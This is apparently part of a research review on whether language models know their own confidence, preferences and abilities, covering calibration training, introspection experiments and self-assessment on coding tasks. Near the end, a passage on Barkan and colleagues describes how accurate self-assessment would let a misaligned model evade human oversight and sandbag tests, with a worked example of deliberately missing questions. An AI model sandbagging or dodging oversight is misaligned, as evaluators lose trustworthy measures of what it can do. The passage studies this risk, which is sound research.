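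The copies ranked answers about equally well, but the copy that matched the internal measure stated much more accurate figures. One likely reason is that the internal measure gives a graded target for every question, while a single right or wrong result is a noisy guide to a probability. The maths result is surprising because corrections often fail on new kinds of question, and it may not hold for other models.

 

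Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, make faithfulness the main goal. Their models attach a confidence figure to every sentence of a reply, and software estimates the internal confidence in that sentence from its agreement with other samples. The main reward depends on how close the two figures are, and smaller parts of the score cover correctness, calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its own figures will be close. If a reply is more faithful than average, training reinforces it by an extra factor of

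1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicts 0.9 when the actual share is 0.6 gets a factor of 1.91, and a perfect prediction gets 2.

After training on only 2,000 questions from one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B raised its average faithfulness score across ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same number of questions, rose from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them more faithful, but the smaller models had an advantage because they had trained on much the same measure that the test used. Without the extra factor, Llama still reached 0.77 but Qwen scored only 0.51, so Qwen's whole gain depended on it.

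Agreement between samples is only one way to estimate internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three such estimates, applied to the same written reasoning, gave different results for how faithful a model was. The model may therefore have no single state of confidence for its words to match. This weakens the feasibility argument, which assumes a well-defined target inside the model. Yona and colleagues could reply that they have a specific target, the chance that the model would give the same answer again, which readers can understand and use whatever the other estimates show.

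Training can also change a model's internal confidence without changing its reports. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for agreement among its right answers and disagreement among its wrong ones. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would earn less under this reward than one whose wrong answers varied. Consistency would become a better sign of correctness, but a user would still have to sample several replies to see it.

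### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar topics

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when someone trains them to predict their own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning. This let them calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is

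consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

In one study, researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy before it answered, and tested it on topics left out of the training data. On those topics, the average correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

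These two figures are not directly comparable. The first comes from percentages that the models wrote, and the second from a linear probe trained together with small adjustments to the model's weights. The adjusted model could no longer answer questions, so the developer would need the original for that. The probe result shows that models contain or can develop a good predictor of their own accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn to put that prediction into words.

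What the predictor follows depends on the topic, as the results for Qwen3.5-9B illustrate:

| Training and test subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In medicine, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, which differ considerably from the training topics. After training, the model's confidence followed its consistency more closely than its accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the level of chance. In arithmetic, the test topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication and easy addition. On this test, the trained model's confidence followed its accuracy almost perfectly.

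Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on one subject and tested them on others. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Over 38,581 test questions, confidence shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less like the training data. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and learned to track accuracy later and only for questions close to those they had seen.

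Yax and colleagues tested whether the probe had picked up consistency from the final layer, where the model is about to produce its answer probabilities, by retraining everything with the probe halfway through the network. The probe still followed consistency, but its average correlation with accuracy dropped to 0.55, and it mostly lost the ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic.

A model seems able to draw on two sources when it reports its confidence. It can detect how concentrated its beliefs are, which works for any question, or it can remember how well it does on a familiar kind of question, much as an outside observer could. Neither source reveals a firmly held false belief on an unfamiliar topic. This is discouraging for developers who hoped training would expose confident errors everywhere. It is closer to good news for Yona and colleagues, because the first source carries over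 to new topics and is nearly what they want models to express, and they never expected reports to catch honest mistakes. The models tested were small, and larger ones might notice such mistakes if they reason before answering.

### Reports about preferences

Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to appear faithful through shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Li raises a similar problem for explanations. Anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter most in "Paris is the capital of", so a model that gives this explanation has not shown that it has access to its own workings.

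Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. A character always chose the option with the higher total of weight times attribute value. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, for example, a condo scoring 0.9 and 0.8 on these would total 40 and beat one scoring 0.4 and 0.1, which would total 28.

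The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. They then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not see any of their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

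| Comparison with the weights actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that general knowledge about what people like did not help. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The reports then accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 25% to 29%.

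Training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. They introduced 100 new characters, each with a choice to make, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and inferred each model's weights from its choices as before. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most encouraging result for Li's programme, but these weights were not randomly assigned, so a model may both choose the cereal and report the weights that most people would expect. Part of the gain could also come from learning to use the −100 to 100 scale.

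Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Learning a preference from examples may also have taught the models to describe themselves as having it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge. The reports would still help someone predict the model's choices, as long as the stored description stays correct.

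Both Li and Yona and colleagues warn that training changes the model, so an explanation or a confidence label that was accurate at the start can be wrong by the end. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this because it scores each new reply as the model produces it. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of reports does not, so a developer who uses it would have to remeasure the model's behaviour and write new labels as training goes on.

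## The case against treating reports as self-knowledge

A language model can say something true about itself without examining itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it to. Sceptics suspect that a model's stated confidence is often accurate for similar reasons. A chatbot may say it is 40% sure of the date a minor composer died because people hedge about minor composers, or because its training text included warnings that language models get obscure dates wrong. Such habits usually produce sensible figures, but they fail when the model knows an obscure fact well and, more seriously, when it is wrong about a famous one.

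Sceptics can accept that a model's stated confidence often predicts its errors. They worry that people will take a good record as a sign that the model observes its own state, and will then trust its reports where nobody can check them and the usual cues are misleading.

### A causal link between state and report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's statement about itself as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the statement. They do not require consciousness or any direct inner perception. They apply this definition to two conversations with Google's Gemini models from late 2024.

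Comșa and Shanahan discuss a case in which Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to real events, since the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan think it far more likely that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work, so they do not count this as introspection.

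The other conversation was about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model does not receive this setting as an input. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. At a low setting, once the prompt explained that it did have a temperature, Gemini described its earlier replies as consistent and focused and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. At a high setting, the same prompt produced odd grammar and no accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan count the accurate estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate.

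But anyone reading the conversation could have made the same inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Song and colleagues asked a model for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence, then asked about its temperature. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. It was no more accurate than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence. The original estimate worked only because wild text usually goes with a high temperature.

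### Privileged access

Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, which Lindsey finds more compelling. A process is introspective only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. Aoki and colleagues illustrate it with hunger. You know you are hungry without looking in a mirror, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

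Stated confidence does not look very private by this standard. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's activations did, but only on factual questions where the two models' results differed. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a predictor that learned from past patterns of right and wrong answers did better than every method it was compared with at predicting which general-knowledge questions two other models would get right, with a calibration error of at most 0.02. Similarly, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than those of other models.

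If an outsider can estimate how likely a model's answers are to be correct as accurately as the model can, the accuracy of the model's own estimates is no evidence of self-knowledge. The model may still use its internal state when it reports its confidence. Another model might match its accuracy because the two learned from similar text and have similar internal states.

### Second-order computation

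In *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess", and bases its report on that. They compare this to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain a description of the values in its memory and act on that description, in addition to using the values themselves.

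Accuracy cannot establish that a model represents the reported state as its own. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be reliable, and the alteration would cause the message, but the rule would not represent the activations as its own state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophical accounts have weaker requirements. On some of them, people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they apply to others, and a model could meet that standard more easily.

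They then re-examine three experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In the earliest, Ji-An and colleagues used a probe to sort sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence. But the probe had learned to detect ethical violations, so the model could succeed by recognising bad behaviour in the text, without knowing anything about its activations.

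To remove that shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still divided the activations into two groups, so a model with full access to them could have learned the division. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to what it would have scored by always naming the more common group. This result removes the evidence that the model has access to its activations, but it doesn't show that the model lacks access, because an arbitrary division may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

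A different version took its labels from the main directions in which the activations varied. Probes given only the input embeddings (the fixed list of numbers for each token before the model processes it in context) matched or beat the model's own predictions.

The next experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. The model knows that the capital of France is Paris, for example, but the prompt presents evidence for Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt:

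| Predicted quantity | Llama 3 70B itself | Probe on two names | Gemma 3 27B itself | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the known answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The probes had no information about the conflict itself. Singh and colleagues suspect the probes picked up something simple, such as how common each name is. The third experiment, by Lindsey, avoids this problem because it changes a model's activations without changing the text.

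Ji-An and colleagues reported that models can control their activations, but their models could do this by writing a kind sentence when the examples called for one. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed by a probe from its activations, and it had to raise the score without knowing what it measured. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. In a test with neutral sentences, the probe's reading for positive sentiment drifted upwards even when the scores were random. Controlling a state is probably harder than reporting it, so this is only indirect evidence about self-reports.

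### Reports that follow misleading examples

If a report depends on the state it describes, irrelevant material in the prompt should not change it much. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test of this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers first steered each model towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers to a set of questions. They then removed the steering and asked the model how it would answer if steered towards joy, for example. Some prompts included sample answers from steering towards a different emotion, such as anger.

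The researchers scored each report by the words it shared with the real answers:

pull = overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the right emotion's answer

Without examples, the average pull towards the wrong emotion was between −0.025 and −0.012, which means the models leaned slightly towards the right answers. Four misleading examples raised it to 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.044 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.114 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers made the models correctly label the source of the examples before answering, the pull was close to zero in all three. A false label produced a clear pull towards the wrong emotion in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

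The effect is small. The steered models' real answers scored between −0.957 and −0.751 on the same scale, and even Llama's shift was only about 14% of the corresponding figure. Even without misleading examples, the reports bore little resemblance to the real answers. More importantly, nobody was steering the models when they gave their reports, so the state they had to describe did not exist. The test shows that models follow examples when they have to guess about a hypothetical state. A confidence rating given straight after an answer could draw on a state that is present, though sample ratings in a prompt might influence it similarly.

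The paper also points out that for any set of reports collected without intervening on the model's states, a mechanism that uses only the prompt could produce exactly the same reports. Even perfect accuracy in an ordinary test therefore cannot rule out such a mechanism. To rule it out, researchers have to change the state, the prompt or both.

### Models that predict themselves

Defenders of introspection have looked for cases where a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. One question might be what the second character of the model's output would be if it were asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

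The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability alone cannot explain Llama's advantage. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

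In another test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

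Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the answer internally and then working out the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Their advantage in predicting their own behavior also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

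Sceptics have two replies. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues argue that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it. Every model resembles itself most, and the team found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this resemblance explains. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would give a model privileged access but deny that it involves second-order computation, because the model only has to run its ordinary process and read off the result.

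Simulation would help less with confidence. A model that simulates its answer could predict what it would output, and perhaps how firmly, but whether the answer is true depends on the world. This may be why the advantage is much clearer when models predict the second character of their answer than when they predict whether it is correct.

### Introspect-Bench

The fine-tuning by Binder and colleagues leaves open whether models have such an advantage before anyone trains them for it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models without any such training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 questions in four tasks, and again the models must answer without written reasoning when they predict themselves:

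| Task | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name the word it would write at a given position, from first to tenth | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict the choice it would make after reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which of five similar questions produced its reply | 36–61% |
| Clues | Recover a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote | 91–99% |

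Naphade and colleagues compared each model's predictions of itself with other models' predictions of it. On average, the models predicted themselves better (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Even Qwen3 235B, which was unusually hard to predict, predicted itself better than the other models did. But every model resembles itself most, which could explain the advantage without self-knowledge, and the clue task was too easy to be a strong test.

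On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model had access to its long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests another explanation. Asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and copying that attention pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer produced 23.9% of the difference. A model that attends to more of the dilemma may come closer to a reasoned answer without any self-knowledge.

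Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its reply to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. When asked which word it would begin with, the model could then answer correctly, although it had not been trained on that kind of question. The researchers offer this as an account of how models learn to introspect. A sceptic could say that the model had linked each question to a word and retrieved that word both when replying and when predicting its reply.

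### Concept injection

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic come closest to meeting the sceptics' demands, because they change a model's internal state directly and then ask about it. Lindsey obtained a direction for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected anything, adding the direction while the model processed the question and its reply.

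A model injected with a concept tends to talk about that concept anyway, so naming it is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. A reply therefore counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own output. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models (the versions that customers use) reported one.

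The low success rate matters less than the absence of false alarms, but Lindsey had to rule out other explanations. An injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes, so Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. This did not make the model say yes more often. The model might also claim a detection just to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey told the model that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections. Random directions had to be about four times as strong to have any effect, and the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

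Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four conditions. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the state's influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than merely put the state into words. Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition, which is similar to the one Singh and colleagues impose.

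In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" when that made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the answer was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and gave a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking its answer against its earlier activations, so its report was grounded in an internal state even though the reason it gave was made up.

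Singh and colleagues point out that in the main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials that had no injection but used a prompt saying the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, but often described these prompts as injections too. That mistake is understandable, because their only other option was to answer that nothing had happened. When the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, the models still failed to tell the two apart. Llama did little better than chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. The researchers could not test Claude because its activations are not available outside Anthropic.

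Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. They also made the task harder. Their prompts contained ten labelled tokens, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to say where, and they scored only the first token of its answer:

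| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10% accuracy. Putting the concept's word in the text instead of injecting the concept produced low accuracy, so an odd word does not have the same effect as an altered activation. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, although the models did not have to say whether a disturbance came from the text or from an injection. The figures are also somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts the models located best in earlier trials. When they shuffled digit labels, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

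Zou and colleagues traced the model's reports of injections to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group controls whether the model reports an injection, and the other mostly determines which position it names. When the researchers gave the two groups activations from injections at different positions, the model named the position from the second group's activations in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the first group's in only 3% to 5%.

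*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, where signs of an injected disturbance suppress components that otherwise produce the answer "no". The model's ability to detect injections came from post-training. Before post-training, it claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Post-training also seems to have concealed part of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

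The injection experiments show that some reports depend on internal states, so sceptics can no longer rule this out in principle. But an injection is an artificial disturbance that never occurs in normal use, and a model that detects one might still be unable to tell whether it knows an answer or is guessing.

### Testing whether a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to settle the dispute by comparing how a model makes a decision with how it describes that decision. They call a self-report introspective if it is faithful and grounded. If the report and the decision use the same parts of the model, that is evidence the report is grounded.

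Researchers adapted the experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues taught models hidden preference weights through examples of choices. They trained Qwen3-32B through an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, and never trained it to report its preferences. After 1,000 steps, the preference weights inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

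The model had therefore learned to act on the preferences long before it could describe them. Atkinson and colleagues found that by the time it could describe them, the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Their explanation is that the model can describe a preference only if the preference appears before the layers that produce descriptions. They tested this on Qwen3-14B. Training all 40 layers did not teach it to report faithfully, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports much more faithful.

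For the shared-cause test, the researchers built a pair of small adapters for each of 32 new characters, one on top of the 1,000-step version and the other on top of the 3,000-step version. Both made good choices, but only the second reported them faithfully. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They compared the two lists of contributions by their cosine, the measure Miao and Ungar used to compare the directions of probes.

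Suppose an adapter had three parts, which contributed 4, 1 and 0 to its choices. If they contributed 3, 2 and 0 to its reports, the similarity would be

(4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0) / (√17 × √13) = 0.94

If they contributed 0, 1 and 4 instead, the similarity would be 1/17, or about 0.06, because the model would be using mostly different parts for the two tasks. In the real adapters, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful group and 0.08 for the unfaithful group. The confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

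These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also switched on just the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This is better evidence for a shared cause than an accurate report would be, and the researchers could obtain it without interpreting the reports.

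Researchers cannot yet use the test to judge an individual model. Similarity varied widely within the faithful group, and some faithful adapters scored as low as unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these low-scoring adapters could be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through an unrelated process. All the faithful adapters were on one version of the model and all the unfaithful ones on the other, so differences in how the two versions behave may explain part of the gap between the groups.

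When Qwen3-32B reasoned before replying, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training, with no comparable early collapse. It may have worked out its preferences by considering what it would choose. If so, its reports would be useful, but they would depend on a different process from the one the test detected in immediate replies.

### From preferences to confidence

A model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour can change at different times, so developers have another reason to measure a model's calibration again after fine-tuning it.

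The experiment does not show that confidence reports in deployed models are grounded. The researchers chose the preferences, five numbers per character, and placed them in a known set of extra weights. Nobody has a list of the true weights behind a chatbot's confidence, and the relevant information may be spread through the whole model. Researchers with access to a model's weights could perhaps adapt the test by checking whether the model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain depend on the same parts of it.

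Kumaran and colleagues found more direct evidence in Gemma 3 27B, where they lowered a confidence rating by copying in activations from an answer that the model had rated low. But even a rating grounded in the model's internal state can mislead. If a model strongly associates Sydney with being Australia's capital, that association may produce both its wrong answer and its 95% confidence. A test of whether the answer and the rating share a cause could then give the report a high score, even though users shouldn't trust it.

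Sceptics have a good case against inferring self-knowledge from accurate confidence figures, but a weaker one against using the figures at all. A developer can test whether a model's confidence merely reflects how familiar a subject is by asking it about obscure facts that it reliably gets right and well-known subjects on which it makes mistakes. If its stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, familiarity alone cannot explain the result.

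## Whether models can judge their own ability

Models' reports of confidence in single answers can be useful, at least for some models and after recalibration. Researchers disagree about whether reports about long tasks are useful too. A model rating its answer to a trivia question is judging something that already exists, while an agent rating its chance of repairing a large program is making a prediction before most of what will decide the outcome has happened.

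One reason to doubt that models can judge their own ability is that small errors in estimating each step compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 95% chance of going right, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An agent that estimated 98% for each step would expect to succeed 67% of the time, so an error of three points per step grows to 31 points over the whole task. Real agents do repair some of their mistakes, which improves their chances, but they then also have to predict how often they will succeed in doing so.

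### Why accurate self-assessment could help or harm

An agent that can't judge its own ability takes on work it will fail at. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models tried to fix 50 bugs in Python projects. They submitted a patch in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but the patch passed all the tests in only 18% to 65%. An agent that predicted it would fail could have asked for help or left the bug to someone else.

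Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that the ability to judge its own capabilities would also make a misused or misaligned model more dangerous. In a cyberattack, for example, a failed action can alert the defenders, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker. This ability would also help a model get around human oversight if a failed attempt would expose it.

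Accurate self-assessment would also help a model sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test to look less capable. Suppose a model aims for 45 correct answers on a 100-question test. If it estimates that it can solve 90% of the questions, it will try to solve 50 and deliberately get the rest wrong. If it can actually solve only 60%, it will score 30. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their target by a wide and probably detectable margin. They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several risks from misalignment, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

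### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. In one prompt, they asked the model to estimate its chance of solving the task in a single attempt, without actually solving it, and warned that failure would have serious consequences. In a separate prompt, they asked for the solution. They turned off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because otherwise a model could solve the task before giving its estimate.

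Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling their successes from their failures. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models were still worse at telling successes from failures than several of the other models.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned a dollar, a wrong one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success and whether it accepted in the same response. If it accepted, it attempted the task and was then told the result. The full history stayed in the prompt for the next offer.

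The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. If a is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b is the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

profit = 0.5a − 0.5b

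A model that accepts every contract breaks even on average, as does one that accepts half at random. A model that accepts only the solvable contracts makes an average of 50 cents per contract offered, and one that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones makes 20 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But their discrimination improved only slightly, so most of the extra profit came from declining more often. They already had some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but had gained little from it because they accepted too many of both. No model's average estimate fell to the true rate of 50%, even though the prompt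 told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Most of the decisions made sense given the inflated estimates. For each model, and for each level of profit so far, the researchers found the stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. This threshold correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. If the threshold is p when the profit so far is w, a rational model at that threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

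p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u is the value the model places on a given profit. Set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or −2.33, which means that losing a dollar counts 2.33 times as much as gaining one. A model that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 0.5. By this measure, every model was risk averse.

The result is weaker evidence of rational choice than it looks. Each model wrote its estimate just before its decision, so it could have made the two agree. A model that accepts nearly every contract also passes the test easily, because any low threshold predicts its decisions. And a model that declines at a stated 65% may seem risk averse when it has instead learned from its losses that its estimates are too high, without changing how it states them.

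Still, the experiment suggests that overconfidence provides little lasting protection against a dangerous model. Some models compensated for it after a few failures, and a person using a model could recalibrate its estimates from past results. Poor discrimination is harder to overcome, because recalibration can't fix it.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent resolves by editing code and running commands. After each of up to 70 tool calls, the model estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly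 better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, which eventually erased the difference. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

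### Estimates before, during and after a repair

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about four files. They had one agent write a patch and asked separate agents, running on the same model, how likely it was to work. One gave its estimate before the patch was written and could read the code but not run or change it. Another read the partial record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. A reviewer saw the finished patch, and a second reviewer was told to look for bugs in it before giving an estimate.

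| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
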